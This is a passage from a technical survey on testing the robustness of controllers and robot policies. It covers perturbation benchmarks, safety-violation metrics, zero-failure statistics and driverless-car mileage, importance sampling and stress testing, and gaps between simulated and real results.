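| PPO | 6.5 | 6.7 | 11.1 | 142.9 |
| TD-MPC2 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 20.3 | 149.9 |

A degradation curve for tracking error would be almost flat for all five controllers. But PPO's rudder movement rose almost thirteenfold, which would wear out a real rudder sooner. The classical controller turned more slowly but barely reacted to the noise. When the plant was two masses joined by a spring, however, the classical controller's movement more than doubled under perturbation and TD3 moved least, so the rudder result does not reflect a general difference between classical and learned control.

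The spring problem also shows that a noise test is a poor guide to robustness against other changes. DDPG's tracking error rose by only 7% under perturbation, but by its calculated gain margin, a motor about 18% stronger would make the loop unstable. The classical controller tolerated an elevenfold increase in gain, but less extra delay than any of the learned controllers.

The final test of the underwater vehicle combined a larger turn, rudder limits, unmodelled dynamics like those of Rohrs and colleagues, a disturbance and noise. The classical controller oscillated without limit, while the four learned controllers overshot the new heading by 20% to 58% and then settled close to it. Agyei and colleagues attribute the classical controller's failure to windup, in which the accumulated error keeps growing while the rudder is at its limit. Engineers usually add a correction for windup to such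 controllers, but the LQI formula in the comparison has none, so the result is weak evidence against classical control in general.

### Policies that work from camera images

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such policies on simulated robot-arm tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The table shows the success rates of three policies that perform almost equally well without perturbations.

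| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting position of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Position or number of objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

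OpenVLA-OFT's performance fell relatively little when the wording of its instructions changed, because it ignored them. On one group of tasks, it did about as well with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate dropped almost to zero, and the robot usually carried out the original task. The *Cart Pole* policy that always pushes left is insensitive to changes in its input for the same reason. A test of robustness to wording therefore needs a second test in which the new wording calls for a different action.

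Newer policies do much better on this benchmark. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 98.2% of the original tasks, 87.8% of the perturbed ones overall, and 96.2% of the perturbed ones with a different starting position.

Chen and colleagues tested a policy based on a newer model, π0.5, that uses two arms to insert a battery into a computer mouse. At the highest severity, it retained 0.95 of its nominal performance under changed gravity but only 0.33 under blurred images. The blur altered the images by only 13%, while a brightness change about seven times as large barely reduced performance. The size of a change in pixels is therefore a poor measure of how much it will impair the policy. Performance in this test means how closely the arms follow a recorded demonstration, so a retention of 0.95 does not show that the policy would still insert the battery.

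### Choosing severities

Benchmark designers often choose the size of perturbations without data on how large such changes are in practice. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, reducing a motor to a tenth of its nominal strength counts as a milder change than doubling its strength, because the severity levels are based on the difference from nominal strength instead of the ratio to it. Their combined test for the pushing arm draws the mass of the arm's links from 0.03 to 32 times the nominal value, a far wider range than wear or an ordinary load would cause.

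Fei and colleagues describe their perturbations as modest, but some double the camera's distance from the scene or move the camera around it by tens of degrees. They also sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels by how often four existing policies succeeded. Those policies' success rates must therefore fall from level to level, and a plot of success rate against level cannot show how the policies respond to a physical quantity such as the camera's angle.

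Severity levels are best set by first measuring the variation on the real system. For the battery task, Chen and colleagues found from hardware logs that actions took effect 83 milliseconds late and that commands had an error of 0.020 radians. Both values match the second of four levels, so the first level is too mild to represent that robot and the last two provide a safety margin. Without such data, users can at least compare the results with their own measurements later if severities are given in milliseconds, newtons or degrees.

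### Combined changes

Most tests change one factor at a time, so they can miss failures that occur only when two factors change together. Suppose the steering policy from the lane example has k = 0.9. If the measurements are one step old, the car weaves, but the swings shrink by about 5% a step. If the motor is 20% too strong, the error shrinks by 92% a step. With both changes, the swings grow by about 4% a step and the car leaves its lane.

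Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per condition. Their measure of interaction is negative when

retention under both changes < retention under one × retention under the other

For example, if a policy keeps 0.8 of its success rate under each of two changes alone, multiplying the results gives an estimate of 0.64 under both. The measured retention under both changes was consistently lower than the product, so multiplying single-test results would have overestimated how well this policy performs under a combination.

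Testing every combination of factors is rarely possible. Seven factors with five settings each give 78,125 combinations, or more than 1.5 million episodes at 20 per combination. Testing all pairs at one severity takes only 21 combinations and finds failures like the one in the lane example. Sampling all factors at random in every episode also covers combinations of three or more factors, provided the ranges are realistic.

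### Separate scores for safety

A single score can hide unsafe behavior. In the drawer task, two equally successful policies differed greatly in how often they exceeded their safety budget. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap with a simulated humanoid. The two policies with the highest task scores stayed upright for a full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when their actions were delayed by 20 to 80 milliseconds.

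The remedy is to report violations separately, but they can be counted in several ways. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which robot hands play the piano, uses three measures. The event measure records whether any violation occurs at a given step, the fraction measure records the share of joints or other monitored parts in violation, and the excess measure records how far they exceed the limit.

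These measures can rank controllers differently. Suppose one controller exceeds a joint's limit by 1% of the joint's range on 50 steps, and another exceeds it by 40% on 5 steps. The first exceeds the limit ten times as often, but its excesses add up to only 50% of the joint's range, compared with 200% for the second. If a small excess only causes wear and a large one breaks the joint, the second controller is more dangerous, so engineers need to choose the measure according to how the harm occurs.

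### Tuning to the test

Developers can raise a benchmark score by training on the perturbations in the test. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with the software that produced their benchmark and trained OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a changed camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting position. These results show improvement on the kinds of changes the software generates, but they don't show how the policy would handle a dirty lens or a loose joint.

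A perturbation test gives better evidence about how a policy handles unfamiliar conditions when the policy has not trained on perturbed tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports such a test of another model, which succeeded in 96.75% of the original tasks and 80.03% of the perturbed ones.

Hidden random seeds prevent a narrower kind of tuning. In Wei and colleagues' study, coding agents could try their programs on five visible seeds before a separate grader tested them on 40 hidden ones. Of the 115 sessions that failed, 42 had reached the required 90% on the visible seeds in their last run, so their programs would have looked successful without the hidden seeds.

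However, the agents knew which changes the grader would make, so testing on hidden seeds does not show whether a program can handle other changes. Most of the programs designed for speed fell under changes that their instructions had not mentioned, which suggests that programs often cannot. A benchmark can test for this by keeping some kinds of perturbation secret until the final evaluation. Each round needs new kinds, because developers can train on the old ones once the results are public.

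## Estimating the probability of rare failures

Perturbation tests typically run a controller for 20 to a few hundred episodes in each condition. That is enough to detect a controller that fails in a tenth of its runs, but a safety requirement may concern failures that happen once in 10,000 runs or once in 100 million miles. A controller that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 97% chance. Both will usually have a perfect record, so 300 runs are too few to show which is safer.

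### What a clean record proves

After n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability r is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula that Wei and colleagues use. At that value, the probability of a clean record, (1 − r)^n, is exactly 5%, and at any higher failure rate it is lower still. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

n·r ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and the upper limit is about 3/n

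Showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure in n runs raises the upper limit on the failure probability from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n, so a tester who expects a few failures has to plan for more runs.

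In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) use Hoeffding's inequality to derive another upper limit on the failure probability after a series of runs without a failure. This limit is also valid but much looser. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 runs would take 1.8 million failure-free runs instead of 3,000, because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the fact that a reliable controller's results hardly vary.

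The limit applies to one controller that stays the same throughout the test. Suppose a team tests 20 versions, each with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and releases the first one to complete 3,000 clean runs. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The runs also have to resemble the conditions of use, because a million clean runs in dry weather set no limit on the failure rate in rain.

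### Miles on the road

Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The table gives the miles needed to answer this question and two harder ones, with the human rates per 100 million miles in the top row.

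| Aim | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that cars with a rate 20% below the human one are safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

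The second aim takes more driving because an estimate that precise requires about 96 failures. The third requires enough data to distinguish two similar rates, and the driving needed grows quickly as the rates get closer. For cars with a death rate only 5% below that of human drivers, it takes 215 billion miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it may be impossible to gauge the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many are already on the road.

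Ten years later, Waymo has driven nearly the first distance in the table, 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. This doesn't answer the question about deaths, because the 275 million miles would have to be free of them and Waymo does not report deaths separately. It considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison.

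The evidence is strong for more common outcomes. Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes in which someone was injured, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. With 183 crashes, the uncertainty in Waymo's own rate is only about plus or minus 15%. The human rate is less certain because it relies on an estimate that about a third of injury crashes are missing from police records. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. That is a reduction of 95%, but with so few crashes the true figure could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

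Waymo published this analysis itself, using crash reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator and that other researchers can check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, reached a similar conclusion from earlier data. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers.

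### What an aggregate rate leaves out

Waymo's 82% combines a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections with a 48% reduction in rear-end crashes. Results also vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. But in Waymo's figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction, 90%. The two analyses cover different periods and kinds of crash. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to reflect where its cars drive most in each city, which raises that rate if those areas are unusually dangerous.

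An aggregate crash rate is almost uninformative about safety in a rare condition. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through a certain kind of construction zone, or about 27,000 of Waymo's miles. If the cars had ten times the human rate of injury crashes there, we would expect only one extra crash among 183. Even if they had no injury crashes there, the 3/n upper limit on their rate would still be about 29 times the human rate. The construction-zone errors that led Waymo to suspend freeway driving caused no collisions, so they would not appear in any crash rate.

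Waymo's comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and its cities have no appreciable snowfall. It also pools all the software versions the company has used, so the crash rate describes a series of controllers rather than the current one. Waymo replies that pooling is normal in research on car safety, that most of the miles are recent, and that it evaluates each new version separately before release. But crash records would be slow to show that a new version was worse. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, the cars would have about 7 in the next 5 million miles instead of 3 or 4, but an unchanged version would have 7 or more by chance about one time in 20.

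### Sampling plants at random

The zero-failure calculation also gives a way to test a controller against model error. In randomized robustness analysis, which the control theorists Roberto Tempo, Giuseppe Calafiore and Fabrizio Dabbene helped to develop, the tester draws n plants at random from a chosen distribution, runs the controller on each and notes the worst score. If

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

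then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no more than a fraction ε of all plants would score worse than the worst one drawn. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, n is 688.

To see why, consider the worst 1% of plants. Each draw has a 99% chance of missing this group, so the chance that all 688 draws miss it is 0.99^688, or just under 0.1%. Otherwise, the sample includes at least one plant from the group, and at most 1% of plants can score worse than the worst plant in the sample. Kalra and Paddock use the same formula, with miles in place of plants.

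The number of draws needed does not depend on how many properties of the plant vary, whereas the number of combinations in a grid does. For this guarantee, 688 random plants are enough whether seven properties vary or seventy. The score can depend on those properties in any way, so the method also works for a neural network too large to verify with a proof.

Testing a random sample of plants can bound the fraction that score below the worst sampled score, but it may miss the true worst case. Suppose a controller scores 0 on one car in 1,000, because a heavy load and a slow motor together make the loop unstable, and 100 on the rest. A sample of 688 cars contains no failing car about half the time. The tester would then report a worst score of 100 and correctly conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 1% of cars score lower, although the true worst case is 0. Lowering that limit to one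 in a million at the same confidence requires testing 6.9 million cars.

The fraction also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. If the test samples loads uniformly between zero and the maximum, but real cars mostly run full, the 1% may correspond to a much larger share of real cars. If each score is an average over random episodes, the tester also needs enough episodes per plant to estimate that average accurately, or the worst score may be due to chance.

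### Importance sampling

The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures observed. With plain random sampling, the relative standard error is about 1/√(n·r), where n is the number of runs, r is the failure rate, and n·r is the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. Suppose a controller fails whenever a single disturbance exceeds 4, and the disturbance follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The probability of failure is then 3.2 in 100,000, so collecting 100 failures takes about 3.2 million runs.

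Importance sampling draws the disturbances from another distribution, q, under which failures are common, and then gives each failure a weight to correct for this. If p(x) is the probability density of disturbance x in ordinary use, then

estimated failure probability = (1/n) · Σ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where fail(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 if it does not. In the example, let q be a bell curve of the same width centred on 4. About half of the runs now fail. A failure at x = 4 gets a weight of 0.00034, and one at x = 5 gets only 0.000006, because the test exaggerates its frequency even more. About 450 runs now give the same 10% error as 3.2 million plain ones.

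The saving depends on choosing q well. Corso and colleagues point out that the ideal q would produce only failures, each in proportion to its true probability, and would give the exact answer. But building it requires knowing the probability that the tester wants to estimate. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) reports that researchers commonly guide the choice of q with a surrogate, an approximation of the simulator that takes less compute to run.

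Long runs make q harder to choose because the weights of successive disturbances multiply. If q shifts each of 100 independent disturbances by half a standard deviation, the weights of two runs can easily differ by a factor of 150. A few runs may then dominate the estimate. Corso and colleagues treat very large weights as a sign that q is poor.

A worse error may give no such sign. Suppose the controller also fails when the disturbance is below −4, as when a car can leave its lane on either side. The true failure probability is now 6.3 in 100,000. But a bell curve centred on 4 produces a value below −4 less than once in 10^15 draws, so the estimate from 450 runs will still be about 3.2 in 100,000, with an apparent error of 10%. The failures the tester sees all have tiny weights, and nothing in the results indicates that the estimate omits half of the failure probability.

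Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, protect against this by mixing the two distributions. A fraction α of the draws comes from a distribution concentrated on suspected failures and the rest from the ordinary one, which keeps every weight at or below W = 1/(1 − α). They prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − β, the true failure probability is no higher than

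Z + √(2V·ln(2/β)/n) + 7·W·ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

where Z is the importance sampling estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The last term allows for failures that the sample may have missed. With 450 runs, α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, it comes to 3.8%. In the example with failures on both sides, this limit is correct but about 600 times the true rate. A guarantee that doesn't presuppose knowledge of where the failures are thus costs far more runs than an estimate that does.

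The method works best when the suspected region contains the failures. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated car that must brake to avoid hitting the one in front. A simplified model gave a set of starting speeds and distances that were supposed to be safe, but it assumed the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, while the simulated car could brake at only 3. The failures lay near the edge of the set, where a learned classifier could find them. Ten times as many runs brought the limit almost ten times closer to the true failure probability, compared with about three times closer for plain sampling.

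### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks that testers often treat as one. The table shows each task for the controller that fails when a standard normal disturbance exceeds 4.

| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Is there a disturbance that causes a failure? | Yes, for example 7 |
| Most-likely failure analysis | Which failure is the most probable? | One just above 4 |
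| Failure probability estimation | How often do failures occur? | 3.2 times in 100,000 runs |

If the controller also fails below −4, the third answer changes but the first two are still right, although −4 now ties with 4 as the most probable failure. The most probable failure may be a minor part of the risk if many less probable failures add up to more.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most probable failure. In a simulator, the learner chooses the disturbances rather than controlling the plant. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Because the sum of these logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, maximizing the total reward should lead the learner to the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes the controller fail.

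In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulation where a car merges into the truck's lane while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. They compared stress testing with plain random noise and with diffusion-based failure sampling. Diffusion-based failure sampling starts from random noise sequences, keeps the 30% in which the truck came closest to the car, trains a generative model on them, draws new sequences from the model and repeats.

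| Source of noise | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise in collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

A simple textbook driver model collided in 40.1% of random runs, so the commercial planner was a much harder target than the ones researchers had used before. Both searches found collisions that 2,000 random runs had not.

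The random runs produced no collisions, which puts the truck's crash rate below about 0.15% for this maneuver and this noise, with 95% confidence. These runs are the only evidence about the rate. The 94.6% and 3.1% figures don't estimate it, because both searches were designed to find noise that causes collisions, and Warner and colleagues did not convert the results into a failure rate.

Stress testing also did poorly at the task it is designed for. Its collisions required noise that was far less probable than the noise in the diffusion model's collisions, and nearly all of them followed one pattern. This was partly due to the balance between the two terms in the reward. In preliminary runs, a penalty of 10,000 for not colliding produced collisions in 96% of runs, with an average log-probability of −5,360. Cutting the penalty to 500 raised the log-probability to −2,465 but halved the share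 of runs with collisions. The learner also kept adding noise that did nothing to cause the crash. These problems hardly matter to engineers who want a first example to debug, and stress testing found collisions with about a twentieth of the computation. But the diffusion model's nine collisions were more varied and more realistic. In four of them the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the car, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

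### Splitting and learned failure predictors

Splitting methods estimate a small probability as a product of larger ones. In the standard normal example,

P(x > 4) = P(x > 2) · P(x > 3, given x > 2) · P(x > 4, given x > 3) = 0.023 · 0.059 · 0.023

Each factor is large enough to estimate with about 10,000 runs, so roughly 30,000 runs in total give a 10% error, compared with 3.2 million for plain sampling. For a car, the levels could be distances to the nearest vehicle. The tester takes the runs in which the car came within 5 metres of another vehicle, restarts copies from that moment with fresh disturbances, and counts how many come within 2 metres. The tester then repeats this for each closer level, ending with a collision.

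Splitting requires a score that gets worse before a failure. If a car misreads a red light on an otherwise normal trip, its distance to other vehicles may stay normal until it is in the junction. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) also lacked such a score, and rejected classical methods of this kind because their tests recorded only whether a run failed and failures could be very rare. One of their controllers, which kept a simulated humanoid standing, fell once in about 110,000 episodes, and a program would need many such falls to learn what leads to them.

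The researchers trained a neural network on records of earlier versions of the humanoid controller, which fell much more often, to predict the probability f(x) of a fall from the starting posture x. To find failures, the tester draws many postures, runs the final controller only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats. To estimate the failure rate, the tester draws postures from their ordinary distribution, keeps each with probability √f(x), and weights the results to correct for this selection. The square root minimises the estimate's random error when falls depend on chance during the run as well as on the starting posture.

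| | Humanoid | Simulated race car |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, with the predictor | 33 | 5 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of 3, random testing | 510,000 | 11,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 15,000 | 750 |

The first two rows give medians over five controllers, and the last two are for 95% confidence. For the humanoid, the predictor made finding a failure about 3,000 times faster but estimating the rate only 34 times faster, because an estimate has to include every kind of posture that leads to a fall, in the right proportions, while one dangerous posture is enough to find a failure.

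The predictor also helped choose between controllers. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller from different stages of training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 had never fallen, so the test could not rank those 36. Using the predictor in the same comparison, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

The method depends on the final controller failing in much the same way as its predecessors. If late training removes the old weaknesses and introduces a new one, the predictor may assign a low risk to the postures that now cause falls, and the estimate will usually be too low. The danger was visible in a simpler search that reran the starting postures that had caused falls in training. For one of the humanoid controllers, none of them caused a fall any more, although the controller still had failures.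 Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the predictor, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and relying on the random tests if they produce several failures. They could confirm their estimates only because the simulator could run 20 million random episodes, a check that isn't available to someone testing a real car.

### Errors in the assumed distribution

Every method that estimates a failure rate in a simulator takes the distribution of disturbances as given, and small errors in that distribution can affect the estimate more than the number of runs does. If the standard deviation in the example is 1.1 instead of 1, the probability of exceeding 4 rises from 3.2 to about 14 in 100,000. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The error is also hard to detect from measurements, because a sensor with the assumed distribution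 produces a value above 4 only once in about 32,000 readings.

Assumptions about how long disturbances last can matter even more. Suppose a truck leaves too little room if its estimate of another car's position, averaged over 100 readings, is more than one standard deviation too far to the left. The probability of this is less than 1 in 10^23 if the errors are independent, but 16% if the error stays constant during the run, as it would with a slightly misaligned camera. Each single reading has the same distribution in both cases.

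Warner and colleagues assumed the noise in the truck's sensors rather than measuring it. They modelled it as independent, with a standard deviation that grows with distance (about 2 metres along the road for a car 50 metres ahead), and treated this as the most that a safety specification would allow. They argue that any sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as they estimated from the simulation. This holds for the size of each error but not for how long errors persist in one direction. A sensor could stay within the limit at every reading and still err to the same side throughout the maneuver, and they found that a collision required noise with a leftward bias.

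Like any perturbation test, a search also covers only the kinds of disturbance that the tester put into the simulator. In the truck study, these were errors in the position of the nearest vehicle, so the search could not show what the truck does when its sensors miss that vehicle entirely or its brakes respond half a second late.

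## Whether simulated robustness carries over to real systems

The truck planner's crashes in the last example all happened in a simulator. Most published robustness figures also come from simulators, which are imperfect models. A simulator may give a controller the wrong score, rank two controllers in the wrong order, or produce failures that don't occur in real systems. A simulator that is accurate in one of these respects may still be inaccurate in the others.

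### Scores, ranks and failures

The absolute gap is the difference between a controller's simulated and real scores. Spearman's rank correlation compares orders instead. If dᵢ is the difference between controller i's rank in simulation and its rank in reality, then for n controllers without ties

ρ = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (n·(n² − 1))

This is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose two simulators give these success rates for three controllers:

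| Controller | Real | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 52% | 92% | 49% |
| F | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| G | 48% | 68% | 51% |
| Average gap, ignoring sign | – | 30 points | 2 points |
| Rank correlation | – | 1 | −1 |

Simulator 1 is good for choosing a controller but useless for finding out whether it succeeds half the time. Simulator 2 is good for estimating success rates but ranks the three controllers in reverse order, which does little harm because they are almost equally good. Researchers therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) defines it as the largest real difference in score between a controller and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, averaged over all controllers. For Simulator 2 the differences are 4, 2 and 4 points, so the average is only 3.3 points, or 0.033.

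Testers compare simulated and real failures by sorting them into types and comparing each type's share of the total. The total variation distance measures the difference as half the sum of the absolute differences between shares, and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a robot arm fails in 40% of runs both in simulation and in reality. In simulation, three quarters of the failures are dropped objects and the rest are attempts to grasp the wrong object, while in reality the shares are reversed. The success rates are identical, but the total variation distance is 0.5. An engineer who relied on the simulator would improve the robot's grip when it mainly needs better object recognition.

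### The same policies in simulation and on a robot

For *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of a cheap robot arm and its surroundings. Five policies that had never used data from the real setup each attempted 45 arrangements of objects, once in simulation and once on the real table. Typical tasks were putting objects in a bin or placing one between two others. Four of the policies are trained networks. The fifth is a language model that writes control code and uses one of those networks, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

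| Policy | Successes in simulation (of 45) | Successes on the robot (of 45) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

The simulated and real scores had a rank correlation of exactly 1, but every simulated score was too high. The outcomes differed in 67 of the 225 pairs of runs, and in 57 of those the policy succeeded only in simulation. This was partly because the real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of the nine real ones.

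The perfect ranking is partly due to luck, since the last two policies differ by one real-world success. A random order would have only a 1 in 120 chance of matching the real one, so the simulator clearly gives some information about rank, but Hickok's 95% interval for the rank violation still runs from 0 to 0.169.

Hickok also compared failures across 906 matched episodes, using two separately trained policies. One was trained on real demonstrations and run on the real arm, and the other was trained and run in simulation. On the tasks that required precise placement, the mix of failures was similar (total variation distance 0.13). But in the 144 episodes where both policies failed, they failed in the same way only 47% of the time, not much better than chance. The simulator may not explain all of this disagreement, because the policies had different training data and the objects were not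 in identical positions.

A good result for one simulator is weak evidence about others. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with one real setup, using five policies, nine tasks and 1,115 real runs. The average rank correlation with real results was 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER, which had ranked policies well in its designers' tests.

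The same study examined whether policies show the same weaknesses in simulation as on real systems. For each policy, it rescaled the success rates so that the least harmful kind of change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. The table gives averages over the five policies.

| Change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the scene | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
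| Wording of the instruction | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Layout of the objects | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Not tested |

A team that relied on VLA-Arena would focus on changes in layout, although unfamiliar objects cause more trouble on the real robot. REALM ranks these problems in the right order. However, the scale is relative, so even a perfect match with the real robot would not show that the simulation correctly predicts how much success falls. The real-robot figures also come from only five runs for each policy, task and kind of change.

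Briefly training the policies on data from REALM before testing them in that simulator raised the rank correlation between simulated and real results from 0.70 to 0.88. Without this step, a low simulated score may only mean that the policy wasn't trained on images like the simulator's.

### Simulators learned from recordings

Some newer simulators are neural networks. A learned world model takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy then acts on the generated images, so the simulation runs in a closed loop without equations of motion.

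Google DeepMind's robotics team tested such a model, based on its video generator Veo, against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot policy. The model ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real trials showed. Simulated success is therefore not always an upper bound on real success, although Hickok recommends treating it as one.

The team also edited the starting images to add an unfamiliar object, a distracting soft toy, or a colored cloth, and recreated the edited scenes on a real table. The model correctly predicted that toys would hurt the best policy's performance least and unfamiliar objects most. Other edited scenes contained hazards, and some of the unsafe behavior in the generated videos also occurred on the real robot. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.97 between another learned model's results and a public leaderboard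 of real tests, again for eight policies.

Failures are harder to reproduce. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven learned models, mostly with a conventional simulator, which they could rerun to measure how much its results varied by chance. On 20 tasks for two-armed robots, they correlated success rates across five policies and did the same for the stage at which policies failed.

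| | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failure stages |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional simulator, rerun | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Learned model with the best success correlation | 0.60 | 0.05 |

They also looked for sharp drops in performance and found 60 cases in which a small change in an object's position, angle or size greatly reduced a policy's success in the conventional simulator. For example, one policy always succeeded with a bottle turned by 60 degrees and always failed at 80 degrees. Only two of the seven learned models predicted any decline between those angles, and each predicted a drop of just 20 points. Across all cases and models, the predicted change was too small in 400 of 420 comparisons.

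A degradation curve from such a model could look reassuringly flat. Part of the effect may come from how Zhang and colleagues chose the cases, because a model that puts the drop one step too far along would also show little change at the tested step. But that error would also matter to a tester who wants to know where failure begins.

With 400 runs of two household tasks on a real humanoid robot, the learned models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurs were off by an average of 9 to 24 percentage points. The most accurate model for sweeping up trash was not the most accurate for collecting clothes. This part of the study did not test for sharp drops.

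Training data can explain some of the optimism of simulated results. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt a learned simulator for a four-legged robot from 10,000 rows of recorded data, none of which contained a fall. The rebuilt simulators were accurate on new recordings. When policies trained in them, at most 0.2% of the simulated episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes under actual physics. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it rewards a policy for reaching states where the simulator is too optimistic. The failed policies' simulated states and commands were about seven times as far from the recorded data as those of a policy that worked.

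### Safety limits on real robots

A policy can keep its task performance on hardware and still break a safety limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies in simulation for a small remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. Each policy had a limit on a measure of unsafe behavior. The team then ran each policy on the real hardware, five times with the car and ten times with the Go1.

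Policies trained with domain randomization stayed within the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real robots. Policies trained with SPiDR, the method that did well in the simulated drawer task, stayed within the budget on both. On the Go1, the task reward fell by about the same amount for the two methods. On the race car, domain randomization also did worse at the task because the car often overshot its target. With a third method, RAMU, the Go1 followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, but As and colleagues used RAMU's default settings.

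They also proved a limit on how much worse the real cost can be:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γ·L/(1 − γ)) · average mismatch

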